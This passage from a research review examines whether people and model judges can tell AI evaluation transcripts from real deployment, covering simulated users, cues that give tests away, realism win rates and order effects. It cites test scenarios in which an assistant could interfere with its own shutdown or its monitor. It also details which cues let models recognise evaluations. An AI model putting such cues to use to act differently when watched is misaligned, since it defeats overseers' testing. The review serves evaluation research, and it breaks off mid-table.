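The way people think about the material may matter too. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more sensitive to missing information when they thought in concrete rather than abstract terms, and that their judgments were more moderate as a result. This held for minor features as well as major ones. If the finding applies to reviewers, "the assistant edits the payment code at four on a Friday" should bring more omissions to mind than "the assistant performs software engineering".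 (Procedures based on findings like these come up later, with other remedies.)

### Knowing that a case is unusual

A reviewer who notices an omission may still not allow for it. In a 1980 experiment summarised in Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a story about a woman on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of welfare recipients, told others that she was atypical, and gave a third group neither description. People generalised from her to welfare recipients as a whole even when they knew she was atypical.

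The experimenters had told these readers about the problem, so the readers didn't have to detect it. They failed at the later step of judging how much a known difference matters. The students with the pruned fault trees are an intermediate case, because they knew the list was incomplete but not what was missing from it.

The firm's report might state plainly that a script stood in for the user and wrote like one experienced engineer. The managers could read and accept that sentence and still expect the assistant to do equally well with 500 people. The parallel is not exact, because a story about a person in hardship is vivid and may shape attitudes in a way that a test score doesn't, and managers about to spend money have a stronger reason to be careful. But the experiment does show that a clear warning can have little effect.

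*Beware of samples!* proposes as a general explanation that people lack the ability to see how the process that produced a sample constrains it, and to correct for this. On this account, they can often draw reasonable conclusions from the cases in front of them, but they treat those cases as if nothing had influenced the selection. A set of coding tasks with known answers is also a selected sample, since tasks with no agreed answer would have been hard to score.

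Training in research doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, by Wells and Windschitl, covers experiments that use too few examples of the category they study. For instance, an experimenter who wants to know whether people treat men and women differently might hire one man and one woman as actors. Any difference in treatment could then be due to sex or to something else about those two actors. Wells and Windschitl tested 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology faculty, and found all three groups insensitive to the problem unless it was rather obvious.

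This study is probably the closest of these to a test designer's work, because the faculty members design experiments for a living. The firm's single script is like the single actor. If the assistant does well with it, the assistant may be good with engineers, or it may just happen to suit that script.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

Reviewers also sometimes miss oddities that are plainly visible. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in full view while attending to something else. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested for it by asking 24 radiologists to search five sets of CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked straight at it.

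Radiologists can also miss abnormalities that, unlike the gorilla, have medical meaning. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a later experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, whereas the radiologists were looking for nodules inside it.

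Experts in the same field can find different things when they have different goals. In another study that Hults and colleagues cite, neuroradiologists who read MRI scans in the routine way missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

Hults and colleagues warn that many medical studies don't isolate inattentional blindness from other kinds of error. For example, a radiologist may half expect to see an incidental problem and so divide their attention between looking for it and the main task. The distinction matters little to a patient, or to a firm whose reviewers have missed a gap, but it matters more in hiring, because cognitive ability predicts how well people divide their attention but seems to predict very little about who notices something truly unexpected.

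Experience can make people more likely to miss something. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare prints, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. When the gorilla covered most of a print and resembled thickened ridges, 9 of 20 novices noticed it, compared with 2 of 20 analysts. The groups were small, and this difference was not statistically reliable when the researchers counted only people who mentioned the gorilla without being asked. When the gorilla was small and at the edge, the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Analysts learn to disregard variations in pressure, which helps them match prints but may have made them miss the large gorilla. Someone who has read hundreds of simulated sessions may similarly have learned to ignore the tidy files and patient users that those sessions have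 in common.

One experiment used text, which is closer to a transcript than a scan is. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one and describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 of the physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75.0% of them noticed it. For the other 46, it was a normal finding from an eye examination, in the middle of a passage about bones, and only 21.7% noticed it. Colleagues who knew a sentence had been inserted found it readily.

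The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Kates and colleagues never asked directly about the sentence and some physicians may have seen it without mentioning it. Even among the 43 physicians who noticed something, only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department.

The comparison suggests that a reader checking whether the assistant fixed the bug will catch a bizarre line more often than a plausible line in the wrong place. Transcripts are far longer than these reports, which probably makes misplaced lines even easier to miss. A transcript has no trace of the live service, and its only trace of the colleague who would approve edits in deployment is the script's approval of each one. That approval looks normal in a coding session, so a reviewer may read past it.

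## Can people tell a test conversation from a real one, and what do they go by?

The radiologists who missed the gorilla were searching for something else, but in several studies from 2025 and 2026, people were explicitly asked to read AI conversations, or parts of them, and pick out the real ones. They almost always caught crude imitations but did little better than chance with good ones, and they seem to have judged mostly by style.

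These studies are closer to a reviewer's work than experiments with word pairs, cars or CT scans. But most of them compare a real user with a simulated one in an otherwise similar conversation, so they provide much more evidence about how simulated users differ from real ones than about gaps in tasks, tools or files.

### Real, templated and AI-written prompts

Researchers who measure the political leanings of chatbots often build prompts from templates such as "Write an essay about X", replacing X with an issue and a position on it. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) suspected that such prompts look artificial, and compared them with real prompts from public chat logs and with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing 20 real examples on each topic.

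Three people and three AI models ranked the prompts in each of 120 sets. Each set had one prompt of each kind, all with the same topic, purpose and political slant. Rank 1 went to the prompt that a real person seemed most likely to have typed, and ties were allowed.

| Judges | Measure | Real | AI-written | Templated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Mean rank (lower is more realistic) | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.53 |
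| Three people | Share of first places | 39.2% | 36.1% | 24.7% |
| Three models | Mean rank (lower is more realistic) | 1.71 | 1.56 | 2.26 |
| Three models | Share of first places | 39.5% | 45.0% | 15.5% |

People put the real and AI-written prompts level and the templated ones behind. The models separated the templated prompts about twice as sharply. Among the models, templated prompts trailed the best-ranked kind by 29.5 percentage points of first places, compared with 14.5 points among the people. (The mean ranks of the two groups aren't comparable, because ties push the average towards 1 and people tied far more often.)

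The models were no better at identifying the AI-written prompts, which they ranked above the real ones. The difference came mainly from prompts that express or ask for an opinion, where the models gave 58.6% of their first places to AI-written prompts and 25.7% to real ones.

The models also agreed with one another more. Chalkidis measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three judges each rank three prompts without ties. The prompts' ranks add up to 3, 6 and 9 if the judges agree completely, and to 6 each if their rankings cancel out. W is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from 6, divided by the largest possible sum, which is 18. Totals of 4, 6 and 8, for example, give W = (4 + 0 + 4) / 18, or about .44.

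The models' W was .65 and the people's was .21. The people's score is no sign of agreement, since three judges ranking at random without ties would average about .33. But it doesn't prove that they held opposing views, because they often saw no difference between the prompts. They tied at least two prompts in 83% of their rankings and all three in 37%, and a judge who ties all three lowers W even when the other two agree.

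One of the three people noticed the stock phrases that filled the templates but decided not to count them against a prompt's realism. The people had a better chance than the models of noticing these phrases, because they saw the sets one after another. Chalkidis gave the models each set in a separate conversation, expecting that they would otherwise recognise the templates within a few turns.

Only three people rated the prompts, and all of them work on AI-related topics. Their written guidelines listed typos and casual wording as possible signs of a real person, and survey-like phrasing and unusual tidiness as possible signs of an artificial prompt. The study therefore shows how people rank prompts once they know what to look for, and a reviewer without such a list might distinguish the templates less well.

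### Can people spot a simulated user?

In the firm's test of its coding assistant, a script takes the place of the user. Many evaluations use an AI model instead, and three studies from 2026 tested whether people could tell these simulated users from real ones.

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations between customers and a customer service system. Ten trained annotators saw pairs of conversations, one with a real customer and one with a simulated customer who had the same profile, and chose which they thought was real.

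In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 360 people online. Each saw some of a user's earlier messages, then chose between that user's real next message and a simulated one. The messages came from chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions.

The study closest to the firm's situation is *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which replays recorded coding sessions with a new assistant and a simulated user. The simulated user has a list of what the original user wanted and when they tended to step in, and stays silent by default. Four annotators compared replayed sessions with the originals.

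| Study | Simulated user | How often people picked the real user |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | General-purpose models | Over 98% |
| Chen and colleagues | A small model trained on real dialogues | 61.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same model after further training on whole conversations | 49.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, chat | Three versions of a small trained model | 51%, 50% and 43% |
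| Wang and colleagues, Reddit | The same three versions | 59%, 48% and 50% |
| Wu and colleagues | A model following notes from a recorded session | 54% |

People easily recognised a general-purpose model that was only asked to play a customer, but had much more trouble recognising models trained to play one. In one of Wang and colleagues' conditions, they chose the simulated message more often than the real one. That simulator was trained by trial and error, and its reward was higher the more a model judge favoured its message over the real one.

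Wu and colleagues conclude that annotators couldn't reliably distinguish their simulated users from real ones. That is fair, but it doesn't prove that the two are indistinguishable, because their 95% confidence interval for annotators' accuracy runs from 48% to almost 60%. The true uncertainty may be wider, since the 312 judgments cover only 52 tasks.

Reviewers can detect some gaps only by comparing outcomes across many conversations. In Chen and colleagues' data, about 51% of sessions with real customers ended with the customer giving contact details, compared with about 12% when a small model trained only on real dialogues played the customer. People still mistook this model for the real customer in 38% of pairs. A single transcript could not have revealed the difference, because plenty of real customers also leave without giving their details.

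The same may be true of the firm's script, which might approve far more edits overall than the engineers would, even if no single approval looks odd.

### What people say gave it away

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one real and one written by an AI model. They asked participants to pick the real one and to describe their cues in their own words. Participants picked correctly 61% of the time overall, 66% when the model was GPT-4o and 56% when it was Llama 3 70B.

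The researchers then analysed the comments of the 58 participants who had picked correctly at least 80% of the time. Of these comments, 82.5% mentioned style. The most common point was tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour, which came up in 49.1%. Formal or overly polished text came up in 21.1%, and excessive politeness in 14%. About half of the comments mentioned content, such as the AI participants agreeing with everyone or explaining too much.

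Restricting the analysis to high scorers was sensible, but it didn't remove all the lucky guessers. Participants judged about six pairs each, so if all 203 had guessed, about 22 would have reached 80%. People can also be wrong about how they made their judgments, and some of these participants may have been. Fourteen per cent of the comments mentioned length, typically saying that the AI replies were longer, although the researchers had told the models to match the length of the human ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the AI replies felt long because they conveyed less in the same number of words, in which case people had noticed a real difference but misdescribed it.

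Longer discussions did not reliably make people more accurate. Their accuracy seemed to rise up to eight comments and was close to chance at 16, perhaps because they lost focus, but only accuracy at eight comments differed reliably from accuracy at one. Coding transcripts can run to hundreds of steps, so it would be useful to know whether the decline is real.

Chen and colleagues also collected reasons, but annotators chose them from a fixed list. When the model Gemini 3.1 Pro played the customer, annotators selected a lack of human imperfections, such as typos and filler words, in 96.6% of cases. In 87.2%, they selected giving too much information at once, whereas real customers tend to mention one thing at a time and wait for a question. They selected excessive cooperation in 81.0%.

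People are usually poor at noticing what is missing, such as typos, but the annotators had instructions to look for typos and could compare against the real conversation. Their list also included failing to mention the user's surroundings, such as a child nearby or a phone running out of battery. Annotators ticked this in 1% of cases or fewer for every simulator. They may have overlooked it even though it was on the list, or real customers may mention such things so rarely that their absence wasn't a useful clue.

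### Which cues sway models?

Much of what we know about individual cues comes from model judges. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* is an early source, a 2025 interim report by three researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. They collected 198 samples of chats and agent sessions, some from benchmarks and some from ordinary use, and each researcher rated how realistic every sample looked. They then asked models about the same samples, using 162 wordings of the question.

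The researchers agreed only moderately on how real the chats and agent tasks looked. The correlation between raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.60 for chats and from 0.48 to 0.67 for agent tasks, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were broadly similar to the researchers', correlating with their average at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent tasks.

The study cannot show how accurate people are, because it used the researchers' own average judgement as the truth. If all three researchers had mistaken a benchmark question for a real one, the study would have counted it as real and marked down any model that recognised it as a test.

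To find the cues, the researchers read the models' explanations for calling some samples unrealistic and made a list of features. A model then marked which samples had each feature, and a regression estimated how strongly each one predicted the models' ratings. The researchers found and tested the features on the same samples, so the results may not fully apply to other samples. The table combines their findings with those of the studies of people.

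| Cue | Did people use it? | Did models use it? | Was it a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | Not measured | Yes, as the strongest sign of a test in chats | Probably, since exam-style benchmarks supplied many of the test samples |
| Placeholder file names, such as "foo/bar.py" | Not measured | Yes, as a sign of a test in agent sessions | Probably, but real developers sometimes use them too |
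| Typos | Yes, as a sign of a real user, usually after a hint | Yes, as a sign of a real user in chats | Good against general-purpose models, poor against trained simulators |
| Formality | Yes, as a sign of AI | Yes, but in opposite directions for chats and agent sessions | Unreliable |
| Requirements that change partway through | Not measured | Yes, as a sign of real use in agent sessions | Uncertain, since a simulated user can also change them |
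| Stock phrases from a template | Weakly | Yes, strongly | Yes, in Chalkidis's prompts |

"Not measured" means no study isolated the cue. The MATS researchers presumably noticed multiple-choice answers when they rated the samples, but they analysed only what influenced the models.

The formality of a system prompt can be a misleading cue. In chats, a formal system prompt made a sample seem more like a test, but in agent sessions it made the sample seem more real. The researchers traced the second result to their own data. They had produced the "real" agent sessions with Aider, an open-source coding tool, and a formal system prompt happened to identify those sessions well, so it was more a sign of Aider than of real use.

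Typos may also become less useful as a sign that a conversation is real. Chalkidis's AI-written prompts came from a model told to use informal grammar, and people ranked them level with real ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators marked the fully trained simulator as lacking human imperfections in only 3.0% of cases. A test designer who reads that typos look real can quickly add some, but this doesn't make the user's decisions more realistic.

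Li and colleagues found that the twelve models in their benchmark relied on different signals. Some of the transcripts came from GDPval, a test built from realistic professional tasks. GPT-5.4 more often based its answer on the underlying task despite signs of a test, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often based theirs on those signs. The question's wording also affected the answers. GPT-5.4 almost never classified GDPval transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind them, but usually did when asked where they came from.

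The models' scores also depended on which model wrote the assistant's replies, though this should have been irrelevant. Li and colleagues had six models generate deployment transcripts and then judge one another's. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like deployment. Differences between the models writing the replies explained about 11% of the variation in scores, and writing style seemed to be the main reason. A model judge may therefore call a transcript realistic partly because of how the assistant writes.

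### Do models notice more than people?

For 50 users from each source, Wang and colleagues compared the majority vote of about six participants with the verdict of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model picked the real message at least as often as the people did in most conditions. The main exception was the best simulator on chat data, where the two did about equally well. The people were paid online participants with no stated expertise in AI evaluation, so a practised reviewer might do better.

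The comparison is less direct for coding sessions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) reports a test in which the model GPT-6 Luna tried to tell real users of coding assistants from a simulated user that had been told its goal. Luna scored 42 percentage points from chance on single replies and 44 on whole sessions, which most likely means it was right 92% to 94% of the time. Wu and colleagues' annotators were right 54% of the time, but they judged a different simulator, which followed a recorded session much more closely. *SWE-WhatIf* describes this second simulator as tending to give passive replies throughout a session. If the annotators noticed this, it didn't help them much.

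Models seem to use more than surface style to tell simulated users from real ones. In *MIMESIS* (2026), general-purpose models matched the measured writing and interaction style of real users more closely than a simulator trained for the purpose. Yet the trained simulator was harder for a model judge to tell from a person, though the judge was still right about 89% of the time. We can't tell from this result what the judge went by, so it doesn't show human reviewers what to look for.

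Older evidence suggests that people are better than models at telling tests from real conversations. The MATS project grew into a larger 2025 paper, in which Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model scored about 83% on the ranking measure that Li and colleagues later used. Needham and colleagues called the models' ability substantial but not yet superhuman. In 2026, Li and colleagues' best model reached 89%, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial model families they tested. The two papers used different transcripts, so we can't say whether models have since overtaken people.

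The best-supported finding is that people notice language that is too clean, too polite or too helpful. It held in both customer service conversations and Reddit discussions, with different participants. The evidence that people miss repeated template phrasing, or notice it and let it pass, comes from only three people. Unlike a typical reviewer reading a single transcript, people in nearly all of these studies knew that at least one option was artificial and could compare the options side by side. These advantages may have affected their verdicts.

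For the firm, this suggests that reviewers would probably notice if a scripted user thanked the assistant too politely, but might not notice if the user approved too many edits, unless someone counted. We don't know whether they would notice a folder called "testbed", because no study has isolated people's use of such cues.

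## Does comparing side by side change the verdict?

The firm's reviewer could judge a transcript from the simulated repository by itself or next to a transcript of a real session. Most studies of how people tell test conversations from real ones have used pairs, but reviewers usually read one transcript at a time. If the two methods lead to different verdicts, those studies are a weaker guide to ordinary review than they seem. The most direct evidence comes from model judges. The evidence on people is less direct and comes from experiments in which they judged products or job candidates separately or side by side.

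### Two measures of realism

In a single-transcript rating, the judge scores one transcript, usually from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). For the realism win rate, the judge reads a test transcript and a real one, knowing that one is artificial, and says which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript, so a higher rate means a more convincing test.

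Some judges favour whichever transcript comes first, or whichever comes second, so researchers can present every pair in both orders. If F is the win rate when the test transcript comes first and S is the rate when it comes second, then:

- balanced win rate = (F + S) / 2
- order effect = S − F

Suppose a model judge picks the firm's test transcripts in 15% of pairs when they come first and 55% when they come second. The balanced win rate is (15 + 55) / 2 = 35%, and the order effect is 55 − 15 = 40 points.

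The order of the transcripts may explain part of this judge's 35% rate of picking the test over the real session. Suppose the judge's only inconsistency is a tendency to pick the second transcript. It then picks the test in both orders for 15% of pairs, the real session in both orders for 45%, and whichever comes second for the other 40%. Balancing the order splits that last group evenly, so it contributes 20 of the 35 percentage points. A judge with no order effect could also produce a rate of 35%, which would be a better sign for the test.

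### Realistic compared with what?

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used the win rate to study coding sessions simulated with Petri. They wanted a measure that would work even if a model recognised a test without mentioning it. In their main scenarios, the model had to fix a bug without changing the project's tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the simulated session over a real one in 4.6% of pairs. The rate rose to 32.8% when the simulating model could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

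To find out how the judge recognised the simulations, Kissane and colleagues skimmed its reasoning for one scenario and chose four features it mentioned: a session that was "too clean", unrealistic user behaviour, artificial pressure, and inconsistent tool results. Another model counted how often each came up when the judge had correctly identified the test. Real materials made the first three less common but the fourth slightly more common, probably because a richer environment is harder for the simulating model to keep track of. People also mention excessive polish, although the reasons people and models give may not be the real ones.

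The judge also mistook some real conversations for tests. Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with one another, using 10 coding sessions and 20 chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Half of the chats involved harmful requests, and the other half involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Sonnet 4.5 rated the coding sessions the most realistic and the harmful chats the least. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

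The choice of real transcripts therefore affects the win rate. If they are all routine coding sessions, a judge can do well by assuming that the more harmful or dramatic transcript is the test. Kissane and colleagues used the mixed set partly for this reason, but they warn that both sets were small (25 and 30 transcripts) and covered only a narrow part of real use.

They had also tried an odd-one-out version, in which the judge looked for one test transcript among many real ones. Long coding sessions made this expensive and sometimes contained more text than the judge could read. The judge also seemed to rely on accidental differences. In one set of mostly short chats, it cited the test transcript's much greater length. Kissane and colleagues doubted that the judge would generally treat length as a sign of a test, and they switched to pairs. Pairs make this shortcut harder to use but don't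 rule it out, since a judge can still compare the lengths of two transcripts.

To check for this, Lim and Neo (2026) cut transcripts to matching lengths in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, and their results barely changed. They also measured how well real sessions do on the same test. They had a model continue ten real coding sessions from partway through, then compared the results with 30 other real sessions. They included real misbehaviour by the assistant in ten of the 30 so that evaluators couldn't identify a test by misbehaviour alone.

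The continued sessions won 42% of pairs, the original real sessions won 43%, and sessions that Petri invented from scratch won 29%. This suggests that a continued session is about as convincing as a real one, even though its win rate is below 50%. However, the opening of each continued transcript was real, which made the judge's job harder than it would be with a full simulation.

The verdict also depends on whether the two transcripts share a task. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave Petri the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had it simulate the rest. With Claude Opus 4.7 as both the assistant and the judge, the simulation won 15% of pairs against the real session for the same task and 21.8% against all 50 real sessions. Two other models showed the same pattern. With the best single improvement to the simulations, the win rate stayed below 20% against the matching session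 but reached 33.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 29.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 against all 50.

Structural alignment theory would roughly predict this, since a shared task gives the two sessions more parts to compare, but the theory is about people and these judges were models.

The amount of text compared also matters. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a companion post to Kissane and colleagues' study, a tool for writing realistic prompts raised the win rate when the judge compared only the first user prompts, but not when the judge compared whole transcripts.

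### When order decides

In a 2026 study for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a research mentoring programme, Menon used ten simulated coding sessions to test how much the win rate depends on presentation. In five sessions, the assistant could interfere with its own shutdown, and in the other five, it could interfere with a system that monitored it. Menon paired each session with ten technical conversations from WildChat, presented every pair in both orders, and repeated each comparison three times.

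| Model judge | Order effect | Balanced win rate in pairs | Win rate implied by single ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 to 43 points | 28% to 45% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 to 9 points | 4.4% to 7% | 0% |

Both judges found the test transcripts more realistic when they came second. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when the transcript came first, but described it as genuine research work when it came second. The effect also appeared with Sonnet 4.5 when Menon generated the sessions using Kissane and colleagues' real materials.

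Other model judges favour the answer shown first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first of two answers on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could be chance. These judges compared answers for quality rather than realism, so the different task may partly explain why their results differ from Menon's.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined a related bias, in which the score a judge gives depends on where each option appears in the list of possible scores. The direction of the bias again differed between models. Varying the order in a balanced way improved agreement with human ratings only for judges with a strong bias.

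Order may also contribute to an inconsistency in Ahlqvist and colleagues' comparison of ordinary Petri simulations with simulations run inside the real coding product. The ordinary simulations did slightly better on average against matching real sessions (15.8% against 13.6%), but the judge preferred the product-based ones in 59.2% of direct comparisons. If realism were a single quantity that the judge measured accurately, the two rankings should agree.

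For individual tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues found 13 such contradictions in 250 cases, all of the same form. The ordinary simulation beat the real session in one order and lost to it in the other, while the product-based simulation lost to the real session in both orders but beat the ordinary simulation in both. Each contradiction therefore depends on a comparison whose winner changed when the order was reversed. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest another explanation, that different transcripts are realistic in different respects, and both explanations could be true.

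Win rates changed depending on whether the conversation came before or after the system prompt and tool definitions in the transcript, especially for Opus 4.7. In the coding tests, however, the product-based simulations still did better than the ordinary ones. Win rates therefore seem more reliable for comparing versions of a test under the same conditions than for estimating how often a test would be mistaken for real deployment.

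### Does a model judge alone reach the same verdict?

Menon also had the two judges rate every transcript alone, from 0 to 10, and averaged three ratings for each. No test transcript had a higher average than the real one, so the win rate implied by these ratings is 0%. When the same judges saw the transcripts in pairs, they picked the test transcript in up to 45% of comparisons, even after balancing.

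Part of this contrast comes from using average ratings to pick the winner. A real transcript with an average of 6.0 always wins against a test transcript with 5.7, just as it would against one with 1.0, but a judge comparing the 6.0 and 5.7 transcripts directly might choose either. The judges rated the real transcripts substantially higher, though, so near-ties probably don't explain the whole contrast.

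Order effects account for another part, because the balanced win rate equals F plus half of the order effect. For Opus 4.5, that half is 3.5 to 4.5 points, which is at least half of its balanced win rate. For Sonnet 4.5, it is 15 to about 21 points, which leaves a substantial part of the rate unexplained. Sonnet 4.5 may really have become less certain when a second transcript was present.

The evidence is limited to two judges from the same company and twenty sessions, ten simulated and ten real. Menon also simplified Kissane and colleagues' instructions, asking the judges which transcript was "synthetic" without mentioning a test of the assistant's behaviour.

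Single ratings aren't always so accurate. Kissane and colleagues found that when Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts one at a time, it sometimes confidently classified real coding sessions as tests. Its ratings also clustered around a few values, while win rates from side-by-side comparisons varied more smoothly. The two studies used different real transcripts. None of Menon's were chosen for being harmful or strange, which may have made them easier to recognise as real.

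A third result comes from the UK AI Security Institute's study, where the two methods largely agreed. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to be a test. Separately, they loaded a single session into a model's context, as if the model had just taken part in it, and asked whether the session had been a test.

When models compared sessions in pairs, most did worse than chance at telling the institute's real coding sessions from simulations of ordinary tasks, and the best was right 62% of the time. When they judged sessions one at a time, they called the real and simulated ones tests at similar rates. With both methods, models recognised the sabotage scenarios, often citing the high stakes.

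The agreement makes the institute's conclusion more credible for the models it tested. One weakness is that all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judge produced its own simulated sessions. For judges other than Sonnet 4.5, the two transcripts in a pair therefore also differed in which model wrote the assistant's replies, and that can affect judgements of realism.

The near-chance result may also be out of date. An accuracy of 62% corresponds to a win rate of 38%, well above the 15% that Ahlqvist and colleagues found with the newer Opus 4.7 on ordinary tasks. The two results came from different simulations and real sessions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to better judges.

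### How people judge one thing or two

People can judge options one at a time, which psychologists call separate evaluation, or together, which they call joint evaluation. Hsee (1996) illustrated the difference with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that was like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), people who saw only the smaller, undamaged dictionary valued it more highly than other people valued the larger one when they saw it alone, but people who saw both valued the larger one more.

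Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, reviewed many such reversals and explained them with the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that features that are hard to judge alone gain influence when the options appear together. For example, most people don't know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number means little to them until they can compare it with another dictionary's. A torn cover is easy to judge without a comparison.

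Hsee (1998) found a similar result with dishes. People judging one set at a time valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a larger set containing the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets side by side, they valued the larger one more.

Later experiments confirm that the evaluation method matters, but changing it doesn't always reverse the preference. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated another of Hsee's 1996 studies with 896 Americans. Participants used an 11-point scale to propose salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and the other with more experience. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, 273 people rated how likely they were to buy candy from students raising money towards a goal.

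| Study | Separately | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and Feldman | Better grades 4.94, more experience 3.89 | Better grades 4.90, more experience 4.80 |
| *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* | Nearer the goal 5.78, farther from it 5.33 | Nearer the goal 4.73, farther from it 5.90 |

Among the programmers, a clear preference shrank to a difference that chance could explain. Almost all of the change came from the experienced candidate, whose proposed salary rose by nearly a point, or about $9,000. The number of past projects probably meant more when participants could compare 70 with 10. Among the students, the preference reversed.

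Comparing options side by side may also change how people think. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* summarises evidence that people take longer over joint evaluations, compare more features and rely less on their feelings. It adds that the features people can judge without a comparison are often qualitative, while those that need one are almost always quantitative.

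Verdicts can depend on the task as well as the display. In experiments with bets, people often choose the bet that is more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports that this inconsistency remained when people could compare the bets more easily while pricing them. Menon's judges ranked the pairs but rated the single transcripts, so the change from ranking to rating may have contributed to the different results.

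### What carries over to reviewers

The broad conclusion probably applies to human reviewers, since both people and models can judge the same thing differently when they see it alone and in a pair. The effect sizes do not apply to people. Menon's order effects differed several-fold between two models from the same company, and evidence on order effects when people judge pairs of transcripts is hard to find. People can look back and forth between two transcripts, which might help, but they have to read one long transcript before the other and may be tired by the second.

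The evaluability hypothesis also suggests which gaps a comparison would help reviewers notice. A reviewer who reads one transcript from the firm's test can easily judge that an error message looks fake or that the user is strangely polite. The reviewer would find it harder to judge whether 60 files is too few, or whether a user who approves nine edits out of ten is too agreeable. Reading a real session alongside the transcript would give the reviewer something to compare these numbers with, although a single session could be unusual.

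A reviewer without that comparison may give too much weight to obvious flaws. As with the dishes, a mostly realistic test with one fake error message might then seem worse than a flawless-looking test that represents deployment poorly. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing reviewers the same AI transcripts both separately and side by side.

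## Which gaps have evaluators missed in practice?

There are few direct experiments on reviewers, but researchers have audited published tests, and companies have explained why their own tests missed faults. These audits and explanations show which gaps evaluators left open, but seldom why.

When a test leaves something out, that does not prove that nobody noticed the gap. If the firm's coding assistant takes down a live service and its test had no live service, it may be that nobody thought of including one. But a reviewer may have mentioned it and the others decided that the assistant would be careful anyway, or everyone may have agreed that it mattered but found no safe way to test it. The test would look the same in all three cases.

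| Type of miss | What went wrong | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | Nobody detected the gap, or nobody could name it | No mention in earlier records, and surprise when the failure came |
| Discounted | Someone noticed the gap, but the evaluators judged it minor | A recorded warning, then a decision to go ahead |
| Unaffordable | The evaluators thought the gap mattered, but closing it would have cost too much money, time, privacy or safety | A stated limitation, with a reason |

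The evidence below comes from people who evaluate AI, although models did some of the sorting and scoring. It shows what a test lacked more reliably than what its designers were thinking. Companies write their accounts after a failure, when the warning signs are easier to recognise, and they choose what to include. Gaps that someone noticed and closed in time are rarely written up, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of gaps reviewers catch.

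### Testing through the API

In the review of sycophancy studies mentioned earlier, which Peters co-wrote, 96% of the 113 studies tested models mainly through the API. Klem and Peters measured how much this choice can matter by giving the same prompts to four models (ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) through both the API and the consumer app. They collected 57,000 responses.

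Klem and Peters studied social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when criticism is warranted. Their prompts were 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. GPT-4o then judged whether each response to a prompt validated the poster, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's framing of the situation.

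A fourth measure, moral sycophancy, needed no judge. Each model received another 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and counted as sycophantic if it told both people they were not at fault.

| Model | Social sycophancy in the app | Social sycophancy through the API |
|---|---|---|
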